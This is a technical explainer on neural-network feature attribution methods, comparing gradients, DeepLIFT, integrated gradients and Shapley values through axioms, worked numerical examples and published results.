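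The example is an anomaly detector that outputs the probability sigmoid(x²), where x is a measurement's deviation from normal. The probability is 0.5 at x = 0 and rises as x moves away in either direction. Raising x from −0.5 to 0 lowers the probability from 0.56 to 0.5, but raising x from −0.5 to 1 increases it to 0.73, so the sign of the effect depends on how far x is raised. At x = 0, even the local effect has no sign, because moving x either way raises the probability. Health risks can behave like this, since being underweight and being overweight are both warning signs.

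The same example shows that a slope and a share can have opposite signs and both be correct. At x = −0.5 the slope is −0.25, so raising x slightly lowers the probability. Relative to a reference of 0, the deviation of −0.5 has raised the probability by 0.06, so its share is positive. Gradient-times-input gives 0.12, which has the same sign as the share but is about twice as large.

The second definition concerns size. When the input changes by h, the score s should predict the new output up to an error e(h):

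C(x + h) = C(x) + h × s + e(h)

The error e(h) must shrink faster than h, so that e(h)/h approaches 0. The gradient g satisfies this by the definition of a derivative, and no other score does. If another score s also satisfied it, the two predictions would differ by h × (g − s), which shrinks faster than h only if g = s. In any direction where another score's prediction differs from the gradient's, the gradient's error becomes negligible compared with the other score's error as h shrinks.

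These proofs are sound, but much of the conclusion is already in the definitions, which cover only changes that shrink towards zero. The proofs also support only the gradient itself, not the gradient multiplied by the input. Gradient-times-input violates the first definition whenever an input is negative and the slope is nonzero, because the product then has the opposite sign to the slope.

The experiments have a similar limit. Potyka and colleagues trained logistic regression models, which apply a sigmoid to a weighted sum, on three medical and banknote datasets. They compared the feature rankings from LIME, SILO and SHAP with the ranking of the model's weights. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs at randomly altered copies of the input, and SILO fits one to training examples that resemble the input. SHAP estimates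 Shapley values and fills in absent features from the training data.

| Dataset | Gradient | LIME | SILO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.166 |
| Banknotes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 | −0.073 |
| Breast cancer | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.378 | 0.272 |

The gradient was certain to get a perfect result, because in logistic regression every slope is the weight times a factor common to all features. SHAP's poor result is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because SHAP scores also depend on how far each feature is from its reference value. For the first person in the diabetes test data, body mass index had the second-largest weight, 2.855, but a SHAP score of only −0.006. That score would be about right if the person's body mass index were close to average. Ranking features by weight tests whether a method gives slopes, which LIME is designed to do and SHAP is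 not.

On neural networks with five hidden layers, the rank correlation with the gradient was 0.84 to 0.94 for LIME and 0.26 to 0.30 for SHAP. No independent correct answer exists in this case, and Potyka and colleagues acknowledge that whether scores should represent local growth is a philosophical question. The gradient was faster to compute, taking less than a millisecond per explanation, compared with 180 milliseconds to more than 3 seconds for SHAP.

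On continuity, they reply that researchers have mostly observed unstable gradients with discrete data, where a "neighbour" is a text with a word removed or an image with altered pixels. They argue that if the model reacts abruptly to such changes, a faithful explanation should change abruptly too, and that only a robust model calls for robust scores. The softplus unit is hard to reconcile with this argument. It has one continuous input and is differentiable everywhere, and its output never changes by more than its input, so it is robust by any ordinary standard. Yet its gradient rises from 0.007 to 0.993 as the input goes from 9.5 to 10.5. This change is correct, since the unit barely responds to small changes at 9.5 but does respond to them at 10.5. The example therefore counts more against the claim that robust models call for robust scores than against the gradient.

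### What a complete score leaves open

Methods that use a reference also have a weakness on local questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a feature's score can tell someone about the effect of changing that feature within a limited range around its actual value. It considers methods that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity, as integrated gradients and SHAP do. This form of linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

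Three functions of one input show the difficulty:

- ReLU(x − 10), which has a slope of 1 at x = 12
- min(x, 2), which has a slope of 0 there
- min(x, 14 − x), which has a slope of −1 there

All three functions equal 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 12, so with a reference of 0, every complete method gives x a score of 2. Raising x slightly above 12 increases the first output, doesn't change the second, and lowers the third. The score doesn't reflect these differences because it depends only on the outputs at x = 0 and x = 12.

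The general theorem is that for any behaviour near the input and any number, there is a model with that behaviour whose feature gets that number as its score from every complete and linear method. The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it further away until the score equals the chosen number. This requires a reference outside the region where the model is kept fixed, and a model class that allows such changes. ReLU networks of moderate size are flexible enough. So no test based on the score can tell two local behaviours apart better than guessing if it has to work for every model in the class. The worst-case rates of correct answers for the two behaviours add up to at most 1, as they do for a coin flip.

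Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for sufficiently small changes, the gradient does distinguish a feature that matters locally from one that doesn't. How small the changes must be depends on the model. At x = 9.9 on the biased ReLU, the gradient is 0, and the output does stay the same, but only for increases of up to 0.1.

The theorem concerns what a user can conclude from the scores of integrated gradients, which satisfies completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey summarise it too broadly, as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. The theorem shows that this inference is not valid in general, though the conclusion may be true for a particular rule.

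A worst-case theorem does not show how often the inference fails in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues study a simple family of curves, a × xⁿ − x with a drawn from a bell curve around 0, and find that at x = 1 the sign of a complete score disagrees with the sign of the slope in at least a quarter of cases. Their condition on the reference is slightly too weak to guarantee this. The result holds for references that average zero, but with n = 2 and a single reference of 0.87, the signs would disagree only about 1 percent of the time. Whether a score happens to indicate the sign of the slope can therefore depend on the choice of reference.

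They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction, then tested whether the scores could predict whether raising the feature was better than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. On the tabular data, the gradient, an averaged version of it and LIME sometimes did much better. On the images, every method was close to guessing. So whether local scores are better for local questions depends on whether the network is simple enough over the range of the change.

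### What the jump proves against gradients

At x = 12 on the biased ReLU, the gradient is 1 and the Rescale multiplier is 1/6. We can use either number to predict how the output changes when x falls.

| Fall in x | True fall in output | Predicted from the gradient | Predicted from the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | 2 |

The gradient gives the exact change in output until x reaches the threshold, and the multiplier gives the exact change for the full return to the reference. Gradient-times-input is the gradient's prediction in the last row, where it is wrong by 10. The example therefore shows that gradient-times-input fails as a way to divide the output among inputs. The gradient is still correct as a slope, because the unit's sensitivity changes abruptly at 10 and a sensitivity score that passed smoothly through the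 threshold would be wrong on at least one side.

Shrikumar and colleagues go further and criticise pure gradients for describing only the behaviour at one input and ignoring a range of inputs. That is a fair objection for someone who wants to know what produced the output. But the Rescale multiplier has a corresponding limitation for someone deciding on a small adjustment. It changes from 1/6 at x = 12 to 1/2 at x = 20, although a small adjustment has the same effect at both. Srinivas and Fleuret require scores to stay the same throughout a linear region, because the network computes the same linear function there. They prove that no method with one score per input can always meet both this requirement and completeness.

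Many practical questions fall between these two cases. At x = 9.9, the gradient, gradient-times-input and the Rescale rule all give 0, yet increasing x by 1 would raise the output to 0.9. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs. For one feature and one planned change, this takes a single extra run. A guarantee over a whole range of changes requires more runs. They calculate that about 20,000 are enough to detect, with probability above 90 percent, whether changes of up to 5 percent in ten features can move the output by more than 1 percent, provided the output never changes faster than the input.

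## Two networks that compute the same function: carrying differences through many layers

Completeness determines the score when a unit has only one input. With two or more inputs, many ways of dividing the change among them satisfy completeness. A method for deep networks therefore needs rules for dividing the change at each layer and for combining the layers, and the result can depend on the network's structure.

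### Multipliers from layer to layer

Let Δ stand for a value on the actual input minus the same value on the reference. For a weighted sum y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the bias cancels:

Δy = w₁Δx₁ + … + wₙΔxₙ

The multiplier of input i is therefore its weight wᵢ. Shrikumar and colleagues call this the linear rule. Together with the Rescale rule for ReLUs and sigmoids, it gives a multiplier for every step in an ordinary network.

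The chain rule for multipliers joins the steps. Suppose the inputs x₁ to xₙ feed hidden units y₁ to yₖ, which feed an output z. The multiplier from input i to the output is then

m(xᵢ, z) = m(xᵢ, y₁) × m(y₁, z) + … + m(xᵢ, yₖ) × m(yₖ, z)

Each term is the product of the multipliers along one route from the input to the output. Ordinary backpropagation combines slopes in the same way, so after two forward passes record the activations on the input and the reference, one backward pass computes the multipliers for all inputs.

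A short proof shows that completeness carries over from the single steps to the whole. The contributions of all inputs add up to

Σᵢ m(xᵢ, z)Δxᵢ = Σⱼ m(yⱼ, z) × (Σᵢ m(xᵢ, yⱼ)Δxᵢ) = Σⱼ m(yⱼ, z)Δyⱼ = Δz

The first equality applies the chain rule and changes the order of summation. The bracket is the total contribution to hidden unit j, which equals Δyⱼ if completeness holds for that unit. The last equality follows from completeness between the hidden units and the output. Repeating the argument layer by layer extends it to any depth, provided every operation in the network satisfies completeness on its own.

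Ancona and colleagues restate the procedure in a form that is easier to program. The attributions from DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule equal the difference x − r multiplied by a modified gradient. A program computes this gradient by ordinary backpropagation, except that at each nonlinearity it replaces the slope with the Rescale multiplier, the average slope of the nonlinearity between the unit's sum on the reference and its sum on the actual input. Programmers can therefore override one slope per type of unit in an existing framework without changing the network.

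### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients doesn't pass differences through the layers. It uses ordinary slopes of the whole network F, taken at points along the straight line from the reference to the input. Each point on the line is r + t(x − r), with t running from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input, and the score of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(r + t(x − r)) dt

Here ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope with respect to input i, and the integral is the average of this slope along the line.

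Completeness follows from the ordinary chain rule. As t increases, input i moves at the constant rate xᵢ − rᵢ, so the output changes at the rate

dF/dt = (x₁ − r₁) × ∂F/∂x₁ + … + (xₙ − rₙ) × ∂F/∂xₙ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(r), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. The line can cross the corners of ReLUs without changing this result, as long as it doesn't run along one.

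A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a finite number of points, with one gradient computation per point. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of F(x) − F(r), though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, which was highly nonlinear. They recommend checking the total and adding points if the error is too large. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, which greatly reduces the computation needed to explain thousands of inputs.

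### One function, two sets of scores

The slower method has an advantage, which Sundararajan and colleagues show with two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks subtract 1 at different points, but their outputs are always equal. If x₁ is at least 1, ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) are equal. If x₁ is below 1, the outer ReLU receives zero or less in both networks, so both outputs are 0. With (0, 0) as the reference and (3, 1) as the input, the output rises from 0 to 1, so the scores should add up to 1.

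In f, the inner ReLUs pass on 3 and 1 unchanged, so their multipliers are 1. The sum inside the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while the output goes from 0 to 1, so the outer ReLU's multiplier is 1/2. The first input gets an attribution of 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5. The second enters the sum with a weight of −1, so it gets 1 × 1 × (−1) × 1/2 = −0.5.

In g, the sum inside the first inner ReLU goes from −1 to 2 and the ReLU's output goes from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The sum inside the outer ReLU and that ReLU's output both go from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The first input now gets 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 and the second gets 1 × 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1.

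Integrated gradients averages the slopes along the line of points (3t, t), where both networks output ReLU(2t − 1). The slopes for the two inputs are 0 until t = 1/2 and then 1 and −1, so they average 1/2 and −1/2. The scores are therefore 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and 1 × (−1/2) = −0.5 for either network. Using only the five points t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 would give 1.8 and −0.6, which add up to 1.2 instead of the actual change in output, 1, so five points are too few.

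| Method | f: x₁ | f: x₂ | g: x₁ | g: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Rescale rule | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Gradient-times-input also gives the two networks the same scores, 3 and −1, but these add up to 2. Sundararajan and colleagues report that layer-wise relevance propagation, like DeepLIFT, gives the two networks different scores, but this depends on how the method handles biases. If the biases receive their own shares, both networks get the same scores as with gradient-times-input. If the inputs absorb the biases' shares, each network gets the scores that the Rescale rule gives it.

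### Why average slopes do not combine like slopes

A Rescale multiplier averages a unit's slope over the interval between its sum at the reference and its sum at the input, as if the sum had moved evenly from one to the other. In f, the sum inside the outer ReLU does rise evenly, from −1 to 1, along the line from the reference to the input, and the unit is off for half the way. In g, the sum starts at 0 and falls to −1/3, because x₂ is already growing while x₁ is still below its threshold. It then climbs back to 0 at the halfway point and ends at 1. The outer ReLU is again off for half the way, but its multiplier is 1, because the multiplier depends only on the endpoints, 0 and 1, and a ReLU has a slope of 1 everywhere between them.

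Sundararajan and colleagues put the failure in a general formula, according to which ratios of differences do not multiply:

Δy/Δx ≠ Δy/Δu × Δu/Δx

With a single input x, a single intermediate value u and a single output y, the chain rule holds exactly for finite differences, because Δu cancels in (Δu/Δx)(Δy/Δu) and leaves Δy/Δx. With several inputs, the slope of F with respect to x₁ still has a definition that doesn't mention hidden units, and the ordinary chain rule is one way of calculating it. A multiplier across several layers has no such independent definition. It is defined by the chain rule for multipliers, and completeness guarantees only that the contributions add up to the total change in output.

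In a network with one layer of nonlinear units followed by a weighted sum, the two methods agree exactly, because each unit's sum changes at a constant rate along the line. Deeper networks can produce detours like the one in g. To see how much these detours matter, Ancona and colleagues took networks that classified digits, photographs and film reviews, set randomly chosen groups of inputs to zero, and measured how well the summed scores of each group predicted the change in output. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients performed very similarly on every network except a recurrent one, so Ancona and colleagues recommend DeepLIFT as a faster approximation of integrated gradients in other cases.

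### Is dependence on the wiring a defect?

Sundararajan and colleagues propose an axiom, Implementation Invariance, that requires identical attributions for any two networks whose outputs agree on every input. They argue that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, and that this definition doesn't refer to hidden units. Training could also end at either of two sets of weights for the same function, depending on the random starting values, and the explanation should be the same for both.

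Some of the most familiar ways to rewrite a ReLU network avoid this problem because they leave the Rescale scores unchanged. Reordering the hidden units only reorders the terms of a sum. Doubling a ReLU's bias and incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights also has no effect, since both differences in its multiplier double, leaving their ratio the same, and the changes to the weights cancel. The step from f to g is a less common rewrite that moves a threshold from one layer to another.

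The scores of 2 and −1 are also defensible. If x₁ changes from 0 to 3 first, the output rises to 2, and x₂ then lowers it to 1. In the opposite order, x₂ has no effect and x₁ raises the output to 1. Averaging the two orders gives the Shapley values, 1.5 and −0.5. So the Rescale scores for f match the average, and those for g match the order in which x₁ changes first. The scores for g also match its internal computation, since its two inner ReLUs contribute 2 and −1 to the input of the outer one.

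The main objection is that the network's wiring determines which attribution scores we get, and the scores don't show this. This is a defect for someone comparing two models or explaining a decision to the person it affects, because two heat maps may differ even when the models behave identically. It is less of a problem for someone studying how g itself computes its output.

### Products

The proof of completeness assumed that every operation satisfies it. The rules in the DeepLIFT paper cover weighted sums and units with one input, but not the multiplication of two activations. In the restatement by Ancona and colleagues, a multiplication keeps its ordinary slopes, and they point out that completeness then fails for

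h = ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂)

At (3, 2) both factors are 2 and h is 4, while at the reference (0, 0) h is 0. The slope of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so both slopes are 2. The multipliers of the two ReLUs are 2/3 and 1. The first input's contribution is 3 × 2/3 × 2 = 4 and the second's is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. The contributions add up to 8, but the output is 4.

The error has a simple form. When factors u and v change by Δu and Δv from reference values ū and v̄, their product changes by

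v̄Δu + ūΔv + ΔuΔv

The last term is nonzero only when both factors change, and using the ordinary slopes counts it twice, once for each factor. In h, both factors are 0 on the reference, so the last term is the whole change and the total is twice the actual change. With n factors that are all 0 on the reference, the total would be n times the actual change.

Integrated gradients does not have this problem. On the line (3t, 2t), h stays at 0 until t = 1/3. After that, its slope is 2t with respect to x₁ and 3t − 1 with respect to x₂. The average slopes over the whole line are 8/9 and 2/3, so the scores are 3 × 8/9 = 8/3 and 2 × 2/3 = 4/3, which add up to 4.

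Gated recurrent networks contain many such products. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, multiplies its stored values by gates at every step. Ancona and colleagues trained an LSTM on the same film reviews as the shallow network, where all the methods had agreed, and both networks classified 87.3 percent of the test reviews correctly. On the LSTM, DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients and gave no meaningful results, and they advise against using this form of DeepLIFT wherever inputs multiply each other. The result is evidence against leaving products with their ordinary slopes, but much weaker evidence against comparing activations with a reference.

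Later software fills the gap in different ways. The documentation of *DeepLIFT*, the program Kundaje Lab wrote for its own method, acknowledges that the lab did not design the method for gates. It describes how Poerner and colleagues, in a 2018 comparison of methods on language tasks, treated each gate as a fixed weight and gave all the importance to the other factor. Their version of DeepLIFT was among the most consistent methods in the comparison. But a gate then gets no credit even when it controls the result. If the first factor of h is the gate, x₁ gets 0, although lowering x₁ from 3 to 1 would reduce h to 0.

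For networks with products, Kundaje Lab recommends DeepExplainer, which SHAP, a widely used attribution library, describes as an enhanced version of DeepLIFT. It gives the factor u

Δu × (v + v̄) / 2

and treats v in the same way. This is the Shapley value for two factors, the average of u's effect before and after v has changed. In h, each factor gets 2, and so does each input.

| Treatment of the product in h | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
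|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary slopes | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| First factor as a fixed weight | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Symmetric split | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 8/3 | 4/3 | 4 |

Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, now uses the same symmetric split for products and quotients, and a version of it for matrix products. It treats a softmax as an exponential, a sum and a division. Its DeepLIFT code originally handled a nonlinearity only if the programmer had defined it as a separate module. An exponential written as a plain function call kept its ordinary slope, so two programmers could write the same formula and get different scores. The current code also intercepts common function calls. It still can't access the sigmoids inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM layers, so users who want to explain such a network have to rebuild those layers themselves.

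The symmetric split restores completeness but not Implementation Invariance. For example, a network might multiply three factors, u, v and w, that each go from 0 to 1. If it computes the product as (u × v) × w, the split gives w a score of 1/2 and u and v 1/4 each. If it computes the product as u × (v × w), the split gives u 1/2 and v and w 1/4 each. Integrated gradients gives each factor 1/3 in both cases.

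### Are path methods the only choice?

Integrated gradients follows a straight line, but any other path from the reference to the input also defines a method. As the inputs move along the path, each one collects the changes in output that its own movement causes. For f and g, three paths from (0, 0) to (3, 1) give three answers:

| Path | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 2 | −1 |
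| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |

All path methods satisfy completeness and Implementation Invariance. They also satisfy linearity, which concerns weighted sums of models, and give irrelevant inputs a score of zero, the two conditions that Taimeskhanov and Garreau added to completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that no other methods satisfy all four axioms. Instead of proving this, they cited a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman on sharing the cost of a project among its users.

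*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that the theorem does not carry over from cost sharing to neural networks. In cost sharing, more demand never lowers the cost, and nobody pays a negative share. But a network's output can fall as an input rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. Allowing this admits methods that the theorem excludes, such as those whose paths double back.

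Their counterexample is the function F = x₁ × x₂ with the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). The path goes from the reference to the input through (0, 1) and (1, 1). First, x₂ rises to 1 while x₁ is 0, and F stays at 0. Then x₁ rises to 1 while x₂ is 1, so F rises to 1 and x₁ gets a score of 1. Finally, x₂ returns to 0, so F falls back to 0 and x₂ gets a score of −1. These scores meet all four axioms. But F never falls when either input rises, so no path that moves each input in only one direction, and no average of such paths, could give a negative score here. Sundararajan and colleagues did not state this one-direction condition in their definition, but Friedman's theorem requires it.

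The same detour is a counterexample to another step in their argument, the claim that completeness guarantees Sensitivity(a). The function x₁ × (1 − x₂) rises from 0 to 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 0), and only x₁ differs between those points. But along the detour the output rises only on the last stretch, where only x₂ changes, so x₂ gets an attribution of 1 and x₁ gets 0. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't hold for attribution methods in general. It does hold for methods that give zero to any input equal to its reference value, which include integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on ordinary networks.

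Detours also arise in practice. When the inputs of g move in a straight line, the sum inside its outer ReLU falls before it rises. Researchers who use integrated gradients to divide an output among hidden units therefore work with paths that can double back.

To repair the claim, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no input get a negative score if moving any input from its reference value towards its actual value never lowers the output. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and zero for irrelevant inputs are exactly the averages of paths that do not double back. The proof adds a linear function to the model, steep enough that the sum never falls, then applies Friedman's theorem to the sum and subtracts the linear function's scores. Another theorem extends the result to ReLU networks,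 provided the paths do not run along the corners. The paper leaves open whether the original four axioms allow anything other than averages of paths, including paths that double back.

The repaired result still allows a large family of methods, including the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues had argued that only the straight-line path satisfies symmetry, meaning that it always gives equal scores to two interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal references. In 2021, Lerma and Lucas found other paths that satisfy it. Symmetry does not constrain the path when the two values differ, so a path can follow the straight line when they are equal and a different route otherwise.

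In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) close this gap by requiring that the scores not depend on units of measurement. For example, converting an input from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusting the model to match must leave the scores unchanged. Among single paths that do not double back, only the straight line satisfies both this condition and symmetry.

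They also prove that integrated gradients is the only method to satisfy certain other sets of axioms, without assuming a path. One set includes proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the inputs when the output depends only on the inputs' sum and the reference is zero. For the capped sum with inputs of 3 and 1, the scores must therefore be 0.75 and 0.25, as under the Rescale rule, rather than the Shapley value's equal shares. Anyone who thinks equal shares are fairer in this case has a reason to reject the axiom.

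Another of their results concerns products of powers. For (x₁ − r₁)¹⁰⁰ × (x₂ − r₂), integrated gradients gives the first input 100/101 of the total, in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Integrated gradients is again the only method that divides every such product in proportion to the exponents and satisfies a continuity condition that extends this division to other smooth functions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn still doubt that a single best method exists. No cost-sharing method can have every desirable property, and they suspect that the same is true of attribution.

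## The smaller of two inputs: where a reference does not stop the jump

A reference removes the jump from a unit with one input. With two inputs, a method also has to divide the change in output between them, and this division can jump while the total hardly moves. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network that returns the smaller of two numbers:

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

If i₁ is larger than i₂, the ReLU subtracts the excess. Otherwise the ReLU outputs zero and i₁ passes through unchanged. The same formula gives the number of bicycles a workshop can build when each needs one frame and one pair of wheels, since the scarcer part limits the total. If the inputs are measured in hundreds, 1 and 1.01 stand for 100 frames and 101 pairs of wheels.

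With (0, 0) as the reference, the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 0.01 at (1.01, 1), so its Rescale multiplier is 1. The first input contributes 1.01 directly and −1.01 through the ReLU, for a total of 0. The second input passes through two weights of −1 and contributes 1. At (1, 1.01), the ReLU's input falls to −0.01 but its output stays at 0, so the multiplier is 0. The first input then contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. The output is 1 at both points, but all the credit moves from the second input to the first.

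Integrated gradients gives the same scores. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1.01), i₁ is the smaller input all the way, so the slopes for i₁ and i₂ stay at 1 and 0. On the line to (1.01, 1), they stay at 0 and 1. The line to (1, 1) runs along the corner, where the inputs are equal, so the scores depend on which slope the software uses for a ReLU at 0.

### Why the credit changes hands

In the ReLU with a bias of −10, a slightly larger x only slightly changes where the threshold falls on the line from the reference to the input. In the min network, the reference lies on the threshold, because i₁ − i₂ is 0 at (0, 0). A tiny change in the input can therefore move the whole line from one side of the threshold to the other.

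With a reference of (0, 0.1), the ReLU's input starts at −0.1 instead. The scores at (1, 1.01) are still 1 and 0. At (1.01, 1), the ReLU's input has risen by 0.11 and its output by 0.01, so the multiplier is 1/11 and the scores are about 0.92 and 0.08. Between these two points, the scores still change quickly but now do so continuously.

The same reasoning covers deeper networks. Suppose a ReLU's input is r on the reference and z on the example. If r = 0, its Rescale multiplier is 0 when z is negative and 1 when z is positive. For any other r, the multiplier changes continuously with z, at a rate of at most 1/|r| near the threshold. In a network of weighted sums and ReLUs, the Rescale scores are sums of products of such multipliers, so they are continuous if no unit's input is 0 on the reference. If a unit's reference input is close to 0, its multiplier still changes steeply near the threshold.

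ReLU networks without biases are the worst case for a reference of zeros, because every unit's input is 0 on that reference. Integrated gradients then reduces to gradient-times-input, as the Rescale rule does, because scaling all the inputs towards zero doesn't switch any unit on or off.

### How fast integrated gradients can change

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that integrated gradients may fail this test on networks with ReLU or max units. Their example is

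F(y₁, y₂) = max(y₂ − y₁, y₁ − y₂)

which is the distance between y₁ and y₂. The reference is (0, 0), and the two inputs are (1, 1 + ε/2) and (1, 1 − ε/2), which are ε apart. On the way to the first, y₁ is the smaller number, so raising it narrows the gap and its score is −1. On the way to the second, y₁ is the larger and its score is +1. (The paper swaps the two signs, which doesn't affect the argument.) The scores differ by 2 however small ε is, so no L is large enough.

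This is the same corner as in the min network, since

min(i₁, i₂) = (i₁ + i₂ − |i₁ − i₂|) / 2

By linearity, the jump of 2 in the score for the distance becomes a jump of 1 in the score for the minimum.

For smooth models, the second half of the theorem limits how much an input's score can change between two points. If the gradient is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, the slope for that input never exceeds M in size, and the input's values span a range of width w, then the score changes by at most (M + wL/2) times the distance between the points. The first term covers the change in the input's difference from the reference, and the second covers the change in the average slope. The factor of 1/2 appears because points a fraction t of the way along the two lines from the reference are only t times as far apart as the endpoints, and t averages 1/2.

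We can test how strong the guarantee is by replacing the ReLU in the min network with the softplus ln(1 + e^(kz))/k and increasing k, which also increases L.

| Unit | Score of i₁ at (1, 1.01) | Score of i₁ at (1.01, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus, k = 10 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Softplus, k = 100 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Softplus, k = 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| ReLU | 1 | 0 |

According to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), most recent architectures use smooth units, such as GELU and SiLU, so their gradients are continuous. This rules out a jump in the gradient, but not a steep change, and the paper notes that computing exact Lipschitz constants for deep networks is intractable. For ReLU networks, it describes the standard remedy of averaging the model's output over random noise added to the input. This rounds off the corners, but the guarantee then applies to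 the averaged model, not the original.

### Shapley values with a fixed reference

For two inputs, the Shapley value of the first is

φ₁ = ½ [f(x₁, r₂) − f(r₁, r₂)] + ½ [f(x₁, x₂) − f(r₁, x₂)]

In the min network, the first input to change has no effect because the other is still 0, and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each input therefore gets 0.5 at both (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1), and half of the minimum at any pair of positive inputs.

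Each Shapley value is continuous in x whenever f is, because it is a fixed weighted sum of values of f at mixtures of x and r.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, turn this into a bound. If f has Lipschitz constant L and d inputs, moving from one point to another changes the list of Shapley values by at most 2√d × L times the distance between the points. Each score averages differences between two values of f, so it changes at a rate of at most 2L, and combining d scores multiplies this by √d. For the min network, where L is 1, the bound is 2.83 times the distance, and the true maximum is 0.71 times the distance. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often far too cautious. Still, the bound requires only that the model be Lipschitz continuous, whereas gradient methods need the model's gradient to be Lipschitz continuous.

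The reference has to stay fixed. Some versions of the Shapley value fill in absent inputs with values that fit the present ones, and the resulting scores can be very unstable. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) examines a version that uses only training examples that match the known values exactly. If each of a patient's measurements occurs nowhere else in the data, fixing any one of them leaves only that patient. Whichever measurement is fixed first then gets the whole difference in output, so averaging over all orders gives every measurement the same score. The paper's linear model of diabetes ignored seven of its ten inputs, yet a tiny amount of noise in the data would make all ten scores identical.

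Shapley values are hard to use on large networks mainly because they take so much computation. Sundararajan and colleagues note that for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a single order of the inputs takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than integrated gradients needs. The runs also use mixtures of the image and the reference that may be unlike anything in the training data.

### The case for giving everything to one input

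Sundararajan and colleagues note that with inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, which they call the critical variable, while the Shapley value gives each input half. They consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. Both can be defended for a workshop that builds bicycles from 100 frames and 300 pairs of wheels. The frames determined its output, since 50 fewer pairs of wheels would have made no difference, but it would have built nothing without wheels.

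Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion for inputs of 5 and 1, but they report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5. With a reference of (0, 0), the correct values are 0.5 each. Their values would be correct if the minimum ignored absent inputs, so that the first input alone gave an output of 5 and the second alone gave 1.

Near a tie, there is more reason to prefer the Shapley value to integrated gradients. Sundararajan and Najmi list a condition called demand monotonicity. Under this condition, if raising an input never lowers the output, raising it should not lower that input's score. If i₂ stays at 1 and i₁ rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the output rises from 0.99 to 1. The score of i₁ falls from 0.99 to 0 under integrated gradients, but rises from 0.495 to 0.5 under the Shapley value. Someone comparing two similar cases would draw the wrong conclusion from the integrated gradients scores,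 even if each score is defensible on its own.

### The RevealCancel rule

Shrikumar and colleagues designed a second rule for nonlinear units, RevealCancel, that approximates the Shapley value without trying every order of the inputs. It sorts the contributions to a unit's input into two groups. Let P be the sum of the positive contributions and N the sum of the negative ones, so that the unit's input goes from r on the reference to r + P + N. Two groups can change in only two orders, and averaging over these gives their shares of the change in the output f:

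Δ⁺ = ½ [f(r + P) − f(r)] + ½ [f(r + P + N) − f(r + N)]

Δ⁻ = ½ [f(r + N) − f(r)] + ½ [f(r + P + N) − f(r + P)]

Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ add up to f(r + P + N) − f(r), so completeness holds. Each group has its own multiplier, Δ⁺/P or Δ⁻/N, whereas the Rescale rule uses the same multiplier for both.

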